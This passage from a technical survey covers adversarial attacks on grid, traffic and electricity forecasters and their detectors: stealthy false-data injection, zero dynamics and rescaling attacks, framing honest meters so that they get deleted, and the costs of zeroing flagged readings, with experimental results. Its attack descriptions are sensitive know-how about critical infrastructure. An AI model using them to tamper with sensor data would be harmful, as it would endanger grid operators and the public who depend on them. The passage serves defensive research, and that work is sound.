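This guarantee overstates the difficulty of attacking larger grids. A standard test network with 300 connection points has 1,122 meters, so the formula gives a little over 820. But in simulations, an attacker who could choose which meters to compromise usually needed only 10 to put a specific error into one estimated quantity. Liu, Ning and Reiter found that controlling a random 30% of the meters allowed some hidden attack about 60% of the time on this network, but only about 10% of the time on a smaller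 one with 118 connection points.

### A game between the forecaster and the attacker

If a detector can't stop every harmful perturbation, an operator can train the forecaster to tolerate those it misses. Anand and Pappas treat this as a leader-follower game. The operator leads by choosing a forecaster f, and the attacker, who knows it, responds with the most damaging perturbation that doesn't raise the alarm rate. The operator therefore looks for the forecaster whose worst case is least bad:

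minimise over f, the maximum over a in S(α), of the average of ‖f(y + a) − y′‖²

Here y is a window of true readings, y′ contains the actual values that follow, and α is the false alarm rate the operator accepts. That rate determines the threshold, which in turn determines S(α), the set of perturbations available to the attacker. The operator sets the threshold before the game begins.

The constraint does not limit the size of a perturbation, and some attacks exploit this. Suppose the forecaster's first layer, the encoder, takes each reading and subtracts twice the previous one. An attacker adds 0.01 to one reading, 0.02 to the next, then 0.04, doubling each time. The attack changes the encoder's output by 0.01 at the first step and by nothing while the doubling continues, because each addition is twice the last. After ten doublings the attacker is adding 10.24 to a reading. When the attack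 stops, the output shifts by −20.48.

Engineers call this a zero dynamics attack. It eventually exceeds any fixed size limit, but a detector that scores only the encoder's output can detect almost nothing until the damage is done. A range check on the raw readings could catch it earlier. Not every encoder has this weakness, but in a small experiment on a noisy sine wave, Anand and Pappas found that training had produced one in which such an attack would grow by 39% per step.

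The procedure solves the game only approximately. It trains a forecaster on clean data, uses a gradient method to generate attacks that stay below the threshold, and then trains the forecaster further on the attacked inputs, with the true future values as targets. If the gradient method misses the worst attack, the forecaster doesn't learn to withstand it.

Training against detector-limited attacks reduced error per unit of perturbation by up to 10% compared with training against size-limited ones. On the electricity data, it fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The headline result is reported as a reduction in attacked MAE, but the total attacked MAE was higher, at 225 compared with 154, because the detector allowed a much larger perturbation. The two forecasters faced different kinds of attack, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the training.

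Results on three other datasets compare the forecaster before and after this training:

| Dataset | Clean MAE before | Clean MAE after | Attacked MAE before | Attacked MAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.01274 | 0.06922 | 0.06549 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The forecaster's error under attack fell in every case, but for river flow and births the forecaster had also become more accurate on clean data. The error that the attack added to the river-flow forecast rose from 1.44 to 2.75. Only the traffic result looks like a gain in robustness, with error under attack falling by about 5%.

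The rescaling attack that Anand and Pappas used on the births data needs no access to the forecaster. It relies on the forecast scaling by about the same factor as the readings. Suppose the combined size of the true future values is 1,000 and the detector allows a forecast error of 400. If the forecaster is otherwise accurate, the attacker can multiply the whole window by almost 1.4 without raising an alarm. This calculation uses the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

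This attack caused at least 33% more error than a gradient attack with a small step size. On the three datasets above, the difference ranged from 40% for river flow to 277% for traffic. For river flow, the forecast error under the gradient attack was 8.89, lower than the 10.62 on clean data, which is another sign that the gradient attack was weak. With a larger step size on the electricity data, the gradient attack did about as much damage as the model-free one. Here too, the detectors only raised alarms.

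### False readings that get honest ones deleted

A false reading can cause a detector to flag accurate meters too by shifting the values it predicts for them, as in the first principal-components example. Suppose five meters measure the same 10-megawatt load. Three accurate meters read 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, and an attacker makes the other two read 16. The average is 12.4, so the accurate readings have residuals of about −2.4 and the false ones have residuals of 3.6. With a threshold of 2, the detector flags all five. With a threshold of 3, it would flag only the false ones, but an operator who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to choose that value.

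Statisticians use the term swamping when outliers distort a fit so much that clean data are flagged. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) distinguishes this from masking, in which outliers distort the fit so much that they no longer stand out. Both can happen at once. In an example without an attacker from *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026), ordinary least squares misses several contaminated cases and flags many clean ones.

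The usual remedy is to fit the majority of the data first and then measure each reading's distance from that fit, called its residual. The median of the five meter readings is 10.0, so the accurate readings have residuals of at most 0.1 and the two false ones have residuals of 6. Any threshold between 0.1 and 6 flags both false readings and no others.

The remedy fails once half the readings are false. Without the accurate meter that reads 10.0, the remaining readings are 9.9, 10.1, 16 and 16. Their average is 13 and their median is 13.05, neither of which is near the true load. The usual grid procedure, which deletes the reading with the largest residual and estimates again, gives an even worse result. Measured from the average, the residuals are −3.1, −2.9, 3 and 3, so it deletes the accurate 9.9. The average of the rest is about 14.0, which makes the accurate 10.1 the furthest away, so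 it is deleted too. The two false readings that remain are identical, so the procedure stops and accepts 16 megawatts as the load.

One of the two uncompromised meters always has the reading furthest from the average, because ordinary noise makes their readings differ slightly while the false readings are identical. The operator therefore loses good data, as in an attack that withholds readings, but here the operator's own software deletes it.

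Kim, Tong and Thomas (2013) extended this attack to whole grids in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation*. The attacker picks a group of honest meters and designs false readings elsewhere that give those meters large residuals. The false readings also have the form Hc on the meters that remain after the honest group is deleted. The attack triggers the alarm on purpose, and after the deletions it is as well hidden as the one in the three-meter example.

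This attack needs only about half as many meters as one that stays hidden throughout. Kim and colleagues proved this for noise close to zero, under a condition on how the deletions proceed. They then checked the condition on 408 groups of meters in two test networks, where removing any one group would make the grid's state impossible to determine. The condition held for every group. The groups averaged 13 to 16 meters, so an attacker would need about seven. The attack was designed using a linear model of the grid, but it also worked in simulations with the nonlinear model.

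*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (2014) reports that an attacker can design such an attack from partial sensor data. In one simulation on the network with 118 connection points, the attacker controlled three meters and made four others look like the source of the bad data. If a defense replaced the deleted readings with zeros, the forecaster would have to work from both those zeros and the false readings that remained.

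### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

The failure at half is a general limit. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies a system whose condition evolves by a known linear rule while p sensors observe it. An attacker can make up to q of the sensors report anything. The operator can always recover the true condition if and only if any two different conditions would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation period.

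To see why, suppose the attacker can control q sensors, and two conditions, A and B, differ on only 2q sensors. The operator receives readings in which half of those 2q sensors match A and the other half match B. Either half could be false, so no calculation can determine which condition is real. With one more honest sensor that distinguishes A from B, the operator could decide.

Therefore, q must always be less than half of p. For a single moment, the limit can be much lower. In the three-meter example, a change in the first district's load affects only meters 1 and 3, so the grid can't tolerate even one false meter. The operator can tell that something is wrong, but all three residuals always have the same size, so they don't show which meter to delete.

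Watching the system over time helps because two conditions that produce the same reading at a sensor now may produce different readings later. Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all linear systems, given as many time steps as the system has unknowns, the operator can tolerate false sensors as long as they make up less than half of the total, such as one out of three or two out of five. If the two districts' loads followed a known rule in which each affected the other, two time steps would usually be enough to identify one false meter.

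The assumptions behind this result rarely hold in forecasting. The theorem requires an exact rule with no noise, which electricity demand and traffic don't follow, and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. Even when the assumptions hold, finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is NP-hard. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of their number. For several meters measuring one load at one moment, this method takes the median. In other systems it may tolerate fewer false sensors than the slower search.

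### Protecting some of the sensors

An operator can also protect some meters from tampering. A hidden attack a = Hc must then leave the protected readings unchanged. If those readings alone are enough to determine the grid's condition, only c = 0 leaves them unchanged, so no hidden attack is possible. The operator must protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, which means two in the three-meter example and about 300 in the network with 1,122 meters.

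Protecting fewer meters can still secure part of the estimate. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the smallest set of meters to protect when the operator cares only about certain quantities. In the three-meter example, protecting meter 1 secures the estimate for the first district. If the operator protects only meter 3 instead, an attacker can still add 3 megawatts to meter 1 and subtract 3 from meter 2. This falsifies both district estimates but not the total, so it would not affect a forecast based only on the total.

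This guarantee covers attacks that leave the residuals exactly unchanged. An attacker can still alter the unprotected meters' readings slightly, raising the residuals but keeping them below the threshold. The protected readings limit the resulting error, because false readings that stray far from them trigger an alarm.

### What a certified detector guarantees

Some recent detectors come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can reverse the detector's decision. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) provides one for detectors that judge a whole window of readings. The paper measures the size of a change by dynamic time warping, which compares two series after stretching or shifting them in time to find the best match. If a spike arrives one step late in an otherwise flat series, dynamic time warping can count this as no change, while an ordinary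 point-by-point distance counts it twice, at the spike's old position and at its new one.

The method builds on randomised smoothing but applies it to the detector instead of the forecaster. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of a window, scores each, and compares the median score with the threshold. An attack of limited size can move that median only to a nearby percentile of the original scores. For example, if the attack is as large as the standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the original 16th and 84th percentiles. So if the 84th percentile is below the threshold, no attack of that size can cause an alarm.

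That gives a certified radius r in ordinary distance. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues convert it into a radius e for dynamic time warping:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r is greater than R, and zero otherwise

R measures how much the readings vary between neighbouring time steps over the whole window, and M is the largest such variation at any one step. If r = 1, R = 0.6 and M = 0.2, the certified radius is about 0.62. If R is 1 or more, there is no certificate. A load that climbs steeply every evening has a large R, so it may be hard to certify when demand is changing fastest.

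In tests on three detectors and eight datasets, the share of windows with any certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%, and the average radius from 0.011 to 0.351. More noise generally increased both but could make detection much worse. On one set of server data, doubling the noise from 1 to 2 raised the certified share from 83% to 95%, but the F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.32.

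A certificate means that a decision is very hard to reverse, but the decision can still be wrong. On credit card data, one detector had certificates for 99.86% of windows but an F1 score of only 0.003.

The method did better against actual attacks with a budget of 1.0. On one dataset, the attack cut the undefended detector's F1 score from 0.68 to 0.08, while the certified detector scored 0.95 under attack. An earlier smoothing method, certified only for ordinary distance, scored 0.76. The attack budget was well above the average certified radius and exceeded most of the individual radii, so these scores are experimental results and not guarantees.

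The certificate guarantees that a small change can't hide an anomaly the detector already flags or cause a clean window to be flagged. The second guarantee helps against attackers who want good data deleted. But it also means that if a clean window has a certificate, every perturbation within its radius will go unflagged, including one designed to mislead the forecaster. The certificate doesn't limit the forecast error that such a perturbation can cause, and because it covers the whole window, it doesn't identify which inputs to set to zero.

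## What discarding inputs costs when nobody is attacking

A detector checks every window whether or not anyone is attacking, so many of the readings it zeroes will be genuine. This can harm the forecast by removing information and by inserting a zero where the training data may never have had one. If the detector flagged a reading because something unusual really was happening, the forecast may also miss the event the operator needed to know about.

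### How many readings a false alarm rate deletes

A forecaster that covers the 207 road sensors in METR-LA and looks back 12 time steps receives 2,484 readings per forecast. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system zeroes about 25 of them. If false alarms were independent, the chance that a clean window would have no readings zeroed would be about 1 in 70 billion. To leave 95% of clean windows untouched, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 48,000. With Gaussian residuals, that means raising the threshold from 2.6 to 4.3 standard deviations, which also raises the maximum size of an unflagged attack by 65%.

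The 25 readings lost out of 2,484, about 1%, are the ones furthest from the detector's expected values. With Gaussian residuals, the most extreme 1% account for about 8% of the total variance.

Whether zeroing hurts the forecast depends on why those readings were extreme. In the earlier five-input example, input 1 has a weight of 0.40 and a threshold of 2. Suppose it reads 2.5 without any tampering. Zeroing it moves the forecast by 1.0, while an attacker who raised the input from its expected value to the threshold would move the forecast by only 0.80. Zeroing improves the forecast if the 2.5 was sensor noise, but if it was the start of a real surge, the false alarm does more damage than that attack would have.

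### Why false alarms come together

When something unusual happens, the detector's predictions tend to be wrong for many sensors at once. Suppose the threshold is 2.6 standard deviations, which gives a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary days. If an event raises every reading two standard deviations above its expected value, the detector flags 28% of them, or about 700 of the 2,484. If the event raises them by three, it flags 66%.

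The average false alarm rate doesn't show how false alarms are spread across windows. A rate of 1% could mean 25 deletions in every window, or 12 in most windows and more than 600 in the one window in fifty that covers an unusual event. An operator who measures only the average forecast error on clean data may barely notice the difference, because the bad windows are rare.

Equipment trouble can have a similar effect. Hojjati and Armanfard point out that brief noise, sensor jitter or a few failed channels can make a detector's scores jump while the monitored system is running normally.

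### What a zero does to a neural network

Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, explained why filling gaps with zeros can bias a neural network. In the simplest case they analysed, a network with no nonlinear steps and no constant terms, the average output is

C · μₓ · μₘ

where C depends on the network's size and weights, μₓ is the average input and μₘ is the share of inputs present. If 10% of the inputs are missing, the average output falls by 10%, whatever the missing values were.

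To compensate, they scale up the inputs that remain. In the town with four meters, zeroing meter B in raw megawatts lowered the forecast from 42 to 29.4. Multiplying the three remaining readings by 4/3 raises it to 39.2, which reduces the error from 12.6 to 2.8. During an attack, however, scaling also gives a third more weight to any false reading that escapes the detector.

In standardised data the average input is zero, so μₘ drops out of the formula and the bias disappears. But the formula assumes that readings go missing at random. If a detector deletes high readings during a surge, the average of the remaining inputs is too low, and standardising the data doesn't correct that.

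The experiments used recommendation, medical and genetic data rather than sensor forecasts. On hospital records, a network that filled missing values with zeros predicted a higher risk of death for the same patient as the number of recorded tests rose, although the data showed no such trend. Scaling removed the effect but left accuracy about the same. On a second medical dataset, Yi and colleagues compared ways of filling gaps when predicting five diseases. Plain zeros did about as well as averages, and zeros with scaling did best on all five. For high blood pressure, the model ranked a random patient with the disease above one without it 79.8% of the time with zeros, 79.1% with averages and 81.0% with scaled zeros.

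*GeoMAE* (2025), a forecaster for incomplete sensor data, likewise notes that zeros barely disturb the distribution of standardised data. It adds that filling with zeros works only when few values are missing and the proportion missing matches that in training. Clustered false alarms break both conditions.

### Zeros, averages and estimates compared

In the closest published test of zeroing in forecasting, Hamad and colleagues replaced all of a sensor's readings with raw zeros at forecast time, without retraining the forecasters. They used two traffic datasets, predicted the next hour from the past hour, and increased the share of zeroed sensors from none to all. The forecasters that were most accurate on complete data often got worse fastest as more sensors were zeroed. An operator who chooses a forecaster by its score on complete data may therefore pick one that handles zeroing poorly.

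Their experiment differs from a defence in two ways. They chose the sensors at random, so it measures the loss of ordinary readings rather than extreme ones. They also replaced readings with raw zeros, which distort speed data much more than standardised zeros would. They left the use of averages or the last reading as fill values for later work.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, tested whether estimating missing readings helps. They removed between 20% and 70% of the readings at random, then ran seven standard forecasters on the incomplete data and again after a neural network had filled the gaps. The gaps in the incomplete data were apparently zeros, since the paper's own method simulates extra gaps by setting readings to zero. The table gives the MAE for two of the forecasters, PatchTST (a transformer neural network)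 and DLinear (a linear model).

| Data | PatchTST, gaps left in | PatchTST, gaps estimated | DLinear, gaps left in | DLinear, gaps estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speeds, PEMS-BAY | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.156 | 0.148 |
| Traffic speeds, METR-LA | 0.313 | 0.306 | 0.399 | 0.366 |
| Power transformer, ETTh1 | 0.324 | 0.386 | 0.402 | 0.598 |
| Electricity use | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.210 |

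On the electricity and transformer data, estimating the missing values made all seven forecasters worse, some by a factor of three or more. On METR-LA, it lowered the MAE of six of the seven forecasters but raised the MSE of six. MSE gives more weight to large errors, so the estimates seem to have improved ordinary forecasts while making the worst ones worse.

The test was hard for the estimator, which was trained with only 10% of readings missing but had to fill in up to 70%. Yet Yang and colleagues also found, using air quality records with natural gaps, that all eleven forecasting models they trained did worse when an estimator filled the gaps first.

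Other work found more benefit in estimating missing values. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) found that forecast errors rose and fell with the errors in the estimates, which suggests that a better estimator would help. *TSI-Bench* (2024) compared fill methods on traffic data with half the readings missing in continuous stretches. A neural network that predicted from the filled data had a mean absolute error of 0.376 when another network estimated the missing readings and 0.454 when averages replaced them. When the gaps followed a different pattern, the error was 0.399 with averages and 0.433 with the last reading repeated, but the results for the last reading varied too much between runs to show which method was better.

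An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. In a small example in *Task-oriented Time Series Imputation Evaluation via Generalized Representers* (2024), estimates with an MSE of 0.104 led to a forecast MSE of 0.114, while better estimates, with an MSE of 0.058, led to a worse forecast MSE of 0.140. The comparison is uneven because the data behind the better forecast included half of the real readings, while the data behind the worse one included a third.

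These results count against the assumption that replacing flagged inputs must work better than zeroing them, at least when the forecaster has learned to handle missing inputs. They don't establish which fill value is best.

### Training the forecaster with gaps

An operator can prepare the forecaster by deleting random inputs during training. Suppose each input of a linear forecaster survives with probability q, and the rest become zero. For a target y, the squared error averaged over all the possible deletions is

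(y − qΣwᵢxᵢ)² + q(1 − q)Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

The second term grows with the square of each weight, so spreading the weight over several inputs makes the term smaller than relying on one. Suppose two sensors always show the same value x, which is also the value to predict. With complete data, the prediction is exact whether all the weight is on one sensor or split equally. If each sensor independently has a 10% chance of deletion, the average squared error is 0.10x² with one sensor and 0.055x² with the equal split. Splitting the weight also halves the maximum shift an attacker can cause by controlling only one of the two sensors.

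*MoGERNN* (2025), which forecasts traffic at places without sensors, masks a different random set of sensors in each training batch to imitate failures. Yang and colleagues make a second version of an incomplete window by zeroing 10% of its remaining readings and adding noise. Training then penalises the forecaster if its internal representations of the two versions differ. On the transformer data, this step reduced the MAE from 0.235 to 0.220 with 20% of readings missing, and from 0.448 to 0.288 with 70% missing. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra zeros from that of the noise.

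Adversarial training is no substitute for training on zeroed inputs. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) zeroed 10%, 30% and 50% of a traffic forecaster's inputs and found that adversarial training made almost no difference. Even after training on zeroed inputs, a model can still confuse deleted values with genuine zeros, as *Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network for Urban Spaces* (2025) acknowledges.

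Random deletion also differs from what a detector does, because a detector deletes readings that are far from normal. A forecaster trained on random gaps doesn't learn that a gap is a sign of an unusual reading. It would be more realistic to run the actual detector on the training data and delete whatever it flags, including the clusters of readings during unusual events.

### Correct readings rejected in the 1999 storms

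Weather services record which observations their checks reject. Their systems drop a rejected observation instead of replacing it with a zero, so these records show the harm from losing genuine extremes without any added harm from a fill value.

Two severe storms, Lothar and Martin, struck France on 26 and 27 December 1999. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) examined how ERA-Interim, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, handled the pressure readings from those storms. ERA-Interim typically rejected a surface pressure reading if it differed from a short-range forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals (hPa). That limit is reasonable on most days, but near the centre of a deep storm the forecast itself can be wrong by more than 4 hPa.

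For storm Martin, the check rejected most of the pressure readings near the centre, including the lowest, at 963.5 hPa. A meteorologist's hand analysis showed that all the readings from France were correct. Without the rejected readings, the reconstruction placed the storm too far east. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the case with a method that reduces the weight of outliers instead of rejecting them, the reconstructed storm moved west to where the stations had recorded it, and its central pressure fell significantly.

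The check also rejected the lowest readings for Lothar, but those rejections explain little of the error. The lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa, while the lowest in ERA-Interim was 978.0 hPa. The new method lowered that minimum only to 976.9 hPa at the same resolution and to 974.3 hPa at the highest resolution tested. The model's grid was too coarse to represent so small a storm, whether or not the check rejected the readings.

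France's weather service had a similar problem at the time. Geleyn, Banciu and colleagues, in *The Operational 4D-Var Data Assimilation System of Meteo-France*, report excellent forecasts of the first storm and mixed ones of the second. They attribute part of the failure to the system rejecting too much crucial data once its estimate of the storm had begun to drift from reality. A wrong forecast can reinforce itself this way, because it leads the system to reject the readings that would have corrected it. A rerun with a newer system, which used the observations continuously over time, forecast the second storm far better. ECMWF already had a system of that type in 1999 and still did poorly on this storm, so continuous use of the data wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

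The rejected readings can also be far from where the forecast fails. In June 2008, ECMWF's five-day forecasts for Europe were exceptionally poor. Tavolato and Isaksen linked this to the rejection of balloon and aircraft readings high over North America, most of which were only just outside the limits. Using the rejected readings greatly improved the five-day forecast.

Most of this would not have shown up in averages. Over six weeks in late 2008, the old check rejected 0.58% of 5.4 million pressure reports from land stations, less than the 1% in the road example. In a three-month trial that year, the new method improved results only slightly in the Northern Hemisphere and not at all in the Southern. Most of its benefit came in a few extreme events.

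### Reducing an outlier's weight instead of deleting it

The new method is based on Tavolato and Isaksen's study of 18 months of differences between observations and short forecasts. Large differences were far more common than in a bell curve, and most carried some useful information. Few looked like plain errors once ECMWF had excluded persistently faulty stations. Exceptions included Chinese aircraft that for several weeks in 2007 reported above-freezing temperatures with a minus sign.

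The Huber norm, named after the statistician Peter Huber, fits this pattern. It measures the penalty for a difference x between reading and forecast, in standard deviations, as

ρ(x) = x² if |x| ≤ c, and 2c|x| − c² if |x| > c

The penalty grows with the square of the difference up to c, as in ordinary least squares, and linearly beyond it. ECMWF sets c separately for each type of observation. If c is 1, about 1 reading in 130 should lie more than five standard deviations out, compared with 1 in 1.7 million under a bell curve. An operator who assumed a bell curve would expect almost no false alarms at that threshold but would get them regularly.

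The weight of a reading is its Huber penalty divided by x². The table compares this weighting with a plain cutoff at five standard deviations, which works like zeroing. The pull is the weight times the difference, and it roughly measures how strongly the reading can move the result.

| Difference, in standard deviations | Weight with cutoff | Pull with cutoff | Huber weight (c = 1) | Huber pull |
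|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.83 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.93 |

With the cutoff, a reading's influence grows as the reading becomes more extreme, then drops to zero at the threshold. Huber weights instead let the influence level off below 2, so a correct reading from a storm still counts. This also suggests that a single false reading could do less harm under Huber weights than one placed just under a cutoff. The weather records can't confirm this, because nobody was falsifying the observations. They show the harm strict limits do when nobody is attacking, but not how much an attacker would gain from looser ones.

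In September 2009, ECMWF introduced Huber weights for most conventional observations, such as those from ground stations, ships, balloons and aircraft, and relaxed the rejection limits from about 5 to about 15 standard deviations. In the 2008 comparison, these changes reduced the share of land-station pressure reports that were rejected from 0.58% to 0.19%. The share kept with a weight below 25% rose from 0.11% to 0.42%.

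Current practice is looser still for some data. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* for the version in operation since May 2026 gives example limits for reports from land stations and ships. A difference of more than 3 standard deviations only adds a note to the record, and the system rejects a report outright only from 18 standard deviations. A second check then weights each report by comparing it with a preliminary estimate of the weather that already draws on neighbouring reports. A report can regain influence in later rounds if the surrounding data support it, which a one-off decision to zero an input does not allow. The system still uses reports with weights below 25% but records them as rejected, so counts of rejected reports can overstate how much data ECMWF discards.

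Looser limits can do harm even without an attacker. While testing the Huber method, Tavolato and Isaksen found an Antarctic station whose hourly pressure reports were about 18 hPa off, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. The old limits would have rejected such reports, but some barely passed the relaxed limits and were used with a small weight. They all erred in the same direction, and few other stations were close enough to offset them. Each round of estimates therefore moved a little closer to the false value, which made the next reports look less suspicious. After five rounds, the estimate had moved by about 8 hPa. A separate correction for biased stations then treated the remaining gap as the station's whole bias, so the error stayed in the system. The researchers noticed the fault only because they could compare the results with a second run with the old limits. ECMWF fixed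 it by letting the bias correction handle larger biases.

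## Filters tested against attacks not designed around them

A filter that rejects good data is worth using only if it stops enough attacks to justify the loss. Researchers usually test this with ordinary attacks, which are designed to mislead the forecaster without accounting for the filter. These tests show how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. They can also rule out a defence, because one that fails against ordinary attacks is unlikely to stop an attacker who has studied it.

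### Repairing flagged phone traffic

Ilbert and Zhang (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile base stations in Milan. Each forecast uses a sequence of three readings, from one, two and 24 hours earlier. A classifier first judges whether any reading in the sequence has been altered. If it flags the sequence, a denoising autoencoder trained to recover original readings from attacked ones replaces it with a repaired version instead of zeros. An ordinary forecaster then makes the prediction.

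Ilbert and Zhang describe an attacker with complete information, but they computed every attack on the undefended forecaster, following its gradient for ten steps. They never adapted the attacks to get past the classifier and denoiser.

On clean data, the classifier wrongly flagged about 39% of sequences, which the researchers attribute to the natural variability of call volumes. Mistakenly repairing these sequences evidently did little harm, since the best version of the defence raised the MSE only from 0.0173 to 0.0188. The researchers describe this as retaining 92% of the original performance. A forecaster trained entirely on attacked data had a much higher MSE on clean data, 0.0509.

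The next table shows the MSE without a defence and with the classifier and denoiser. The attacker could move each altered reading by up to 30% of the range of traffic in the training data.

| Sequences attacked | One reading altered | Two readings altered | All three altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0212 → 0.0251 | 0.0276 → 0.0276 | 0.0367 → 0.0347 |
| 50% | 0.0272 → 0.0312 | 0.0434 → 0.0377 | 0.0662 → 0.0507 |
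| 100% | 0.0372 → 0.0395 | 0.0690 → 0.0495 | 0.1145 → 0.0760 |

The defence made the forecasts worse when the attacker altered one reading per sequence, even when every sequence was attacked. It helped most when attacks were widespread and altered all three readings. An operator who expects rare attacks on single readings would be better off without it.

The classifier caught 68% of attacked sequences when one reading was altered but only 57% when all three were. Ilbert and Zhang suggest that the classifier relies on differences between readings, which change little if the whole sequence shifts up or down. The hidden attacks on power grids are similar, in that false readings that agree with one another leave the residuals unchanged.

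### Going back to the last accepted window

In *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, Santana, Silva and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler defence on a Brazilian university's solar plant, which records its output every 15 minutes. The detector summarises each input window in eleven statistics, such as its average, maximum and entropy, and compares them with those of clean windows. If a window looks unusual, the system replaces all of it with the last window it accepted.

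The simulated attacker has some of the training data but not the forecaster. The attacker trains a simpler substitute model, uses that model's gradient to calculate a perturbation in a single step, and adds the perturbation to the real inputs. This calculation does not take the detector into account, and no attack was rebuilt to evade it.

The table shows how much the attack raised the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) above its value on clean data with no detector. The LSTM and the TCN are two kinds of neural forecaster. Of the two detectors in the study, the table uses the one that limited this error better.

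| Attack strength | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, with detector | TCN, no detector | TCN, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 77% | 227% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 218% | 54% | 128% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 369% | 58% | 711% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 499% | 57% | 962% | 22% |

The best-known result is the fall from 711% to 20%. But with the detector running, the weakest attack did the most damage to both forecasters, and the defence barely changed its effect on the LSTM. Small changes were probably harder to detect, since Santana and colleagues found that detection improved with attack strength. An attacker who knew about the detector would therefore have good reason to keep the changes small.

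The defence also depends on having a recent window to fall back on. In two of the three attack patterns, attacked instances came at most four in a row, so good data soon returned. If an attacker triggered the detector all morning, then at noon the forecaster would still be using readings from dawn. The study gives no forecast error for clean data with the detector running, so the method's effect on accuracy when there is no attack is unknown.

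### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* relies on the ability of large pretrained forecasters, including those based on language models, to accept inputs of different lengths. In one test, the detector splits a window of 480 hourly readings into two series of 240, one of odd-numbered readings and one of even-numbered readings. The forecaster makes a prediction from each, and the detector calculates the correlation between the two predictions. The predictions should be similar if the window is clean, but a perturbation designed for the full window often affects the halves differently, so their forecasts disagree. The detector flags the window if the correlation falls below a threshold set on clean data, here 0.915.

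It can be added to a commercial forecaster without retraining the forecaster or accessing its parameters. However, it only raises an alarm, and the alarm applies to the whole window, not to particular readings.

The table gives the results for a black-box attack. Ranges cover different lengths of the shortened inputs.

| Forecaster | Data | Clean windows flagged | Attacked windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
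| TimeGPT | Transformer temperature, China | 0–4.5% | 0–3.0% |
| TimeGPT | Electricity use, Romania | 0% | 3.7–7.3% |
| TimeGPT | Electricity use, northern Illinois | 0.7–5.2% | 0.7–4.5% |
| TimeLLM | Transformer temperature, China | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| TimeLLM | Electricity use, Romania | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| TimeLLM | Electricity use, northern Illinois | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| TimesFM | Transformer temperature, China | 2.9% | 1.9% |
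| TimesFM | Electricity use, Romania | 0% | 0% |
| TimesFM | Electricity use, northern Illinois | 3.9% | 1.0% |

These are good results for a detector that has never seen an attack, but the tests were small. The first row uses 66 clean windows and their attacked versions, so one mistake changes a rate by 1.5 percentage points. The thresholds were meant to flag about 1% of clean windows, but the false alarm rate was often higher and reached 7.2%.

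The detector also worked against stronger white-box attacks on TimesFM. The most damaging attack raised the MAE from 0.257 to 0.665 on the Illinois data, and the detector missed 1% of the attacked windows. Across several tests, about 30% of the missed attacks did not harm the forecast. Others did serious damage, including one that raised a window's MAE from 0.406 to 1.245.

The study argues that an attacker can't easily plan around the detector because the operator can randomly choose how long the shortened inputs are and which ones to compare. It tested several such settings and an attack that altered only some time steps. In these tests, the attacker never tried to make the shortened inputs produce matching forecasts. The operator also keeps the random choices fixed, so an attacker who learned them would face no further randomness.

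Using correlation as the measure leaves another gap, because correlation ignores the overall level and scale of the forecasts. If an attacker multiplies every reading by 1.4, as in the rescaling attack that Anand and Pappas describe, and the forecaster's predictions rise by the same factor, the forecasts from both halves will be 40% too high but their correlation won't change. The study also tried two distance measures, which would reflect some of the change, but it didn't test this attack.

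### Attacking only some time steps

*INTARG* attacks forecasts of household electricity use as the readings arrive, altering fewer than 10% of the time steps. It compares this attack with the one from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), which normally alters every step but was limited here to a similar share. A separate detector judged which inputs had been attacked but did not zero or replace any of them.

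The detector's F1 score was lower for the selective attack in all 18 comparisons. On data from one household, the score ranged from 0.018 to 0.248 for the selective attack and from 0.274 to 0.596 for the other attack. On data from 25 houses in Texas, the ranges were 0.197 to 0.266 and 0.244 to 0.420. F1 also depends on false alarms, so these scores don't show how much less often the detector caught the selective attack. According to *INTARG*, the detector still caught a large fraction of the altered steps but also flagged many clean ones.

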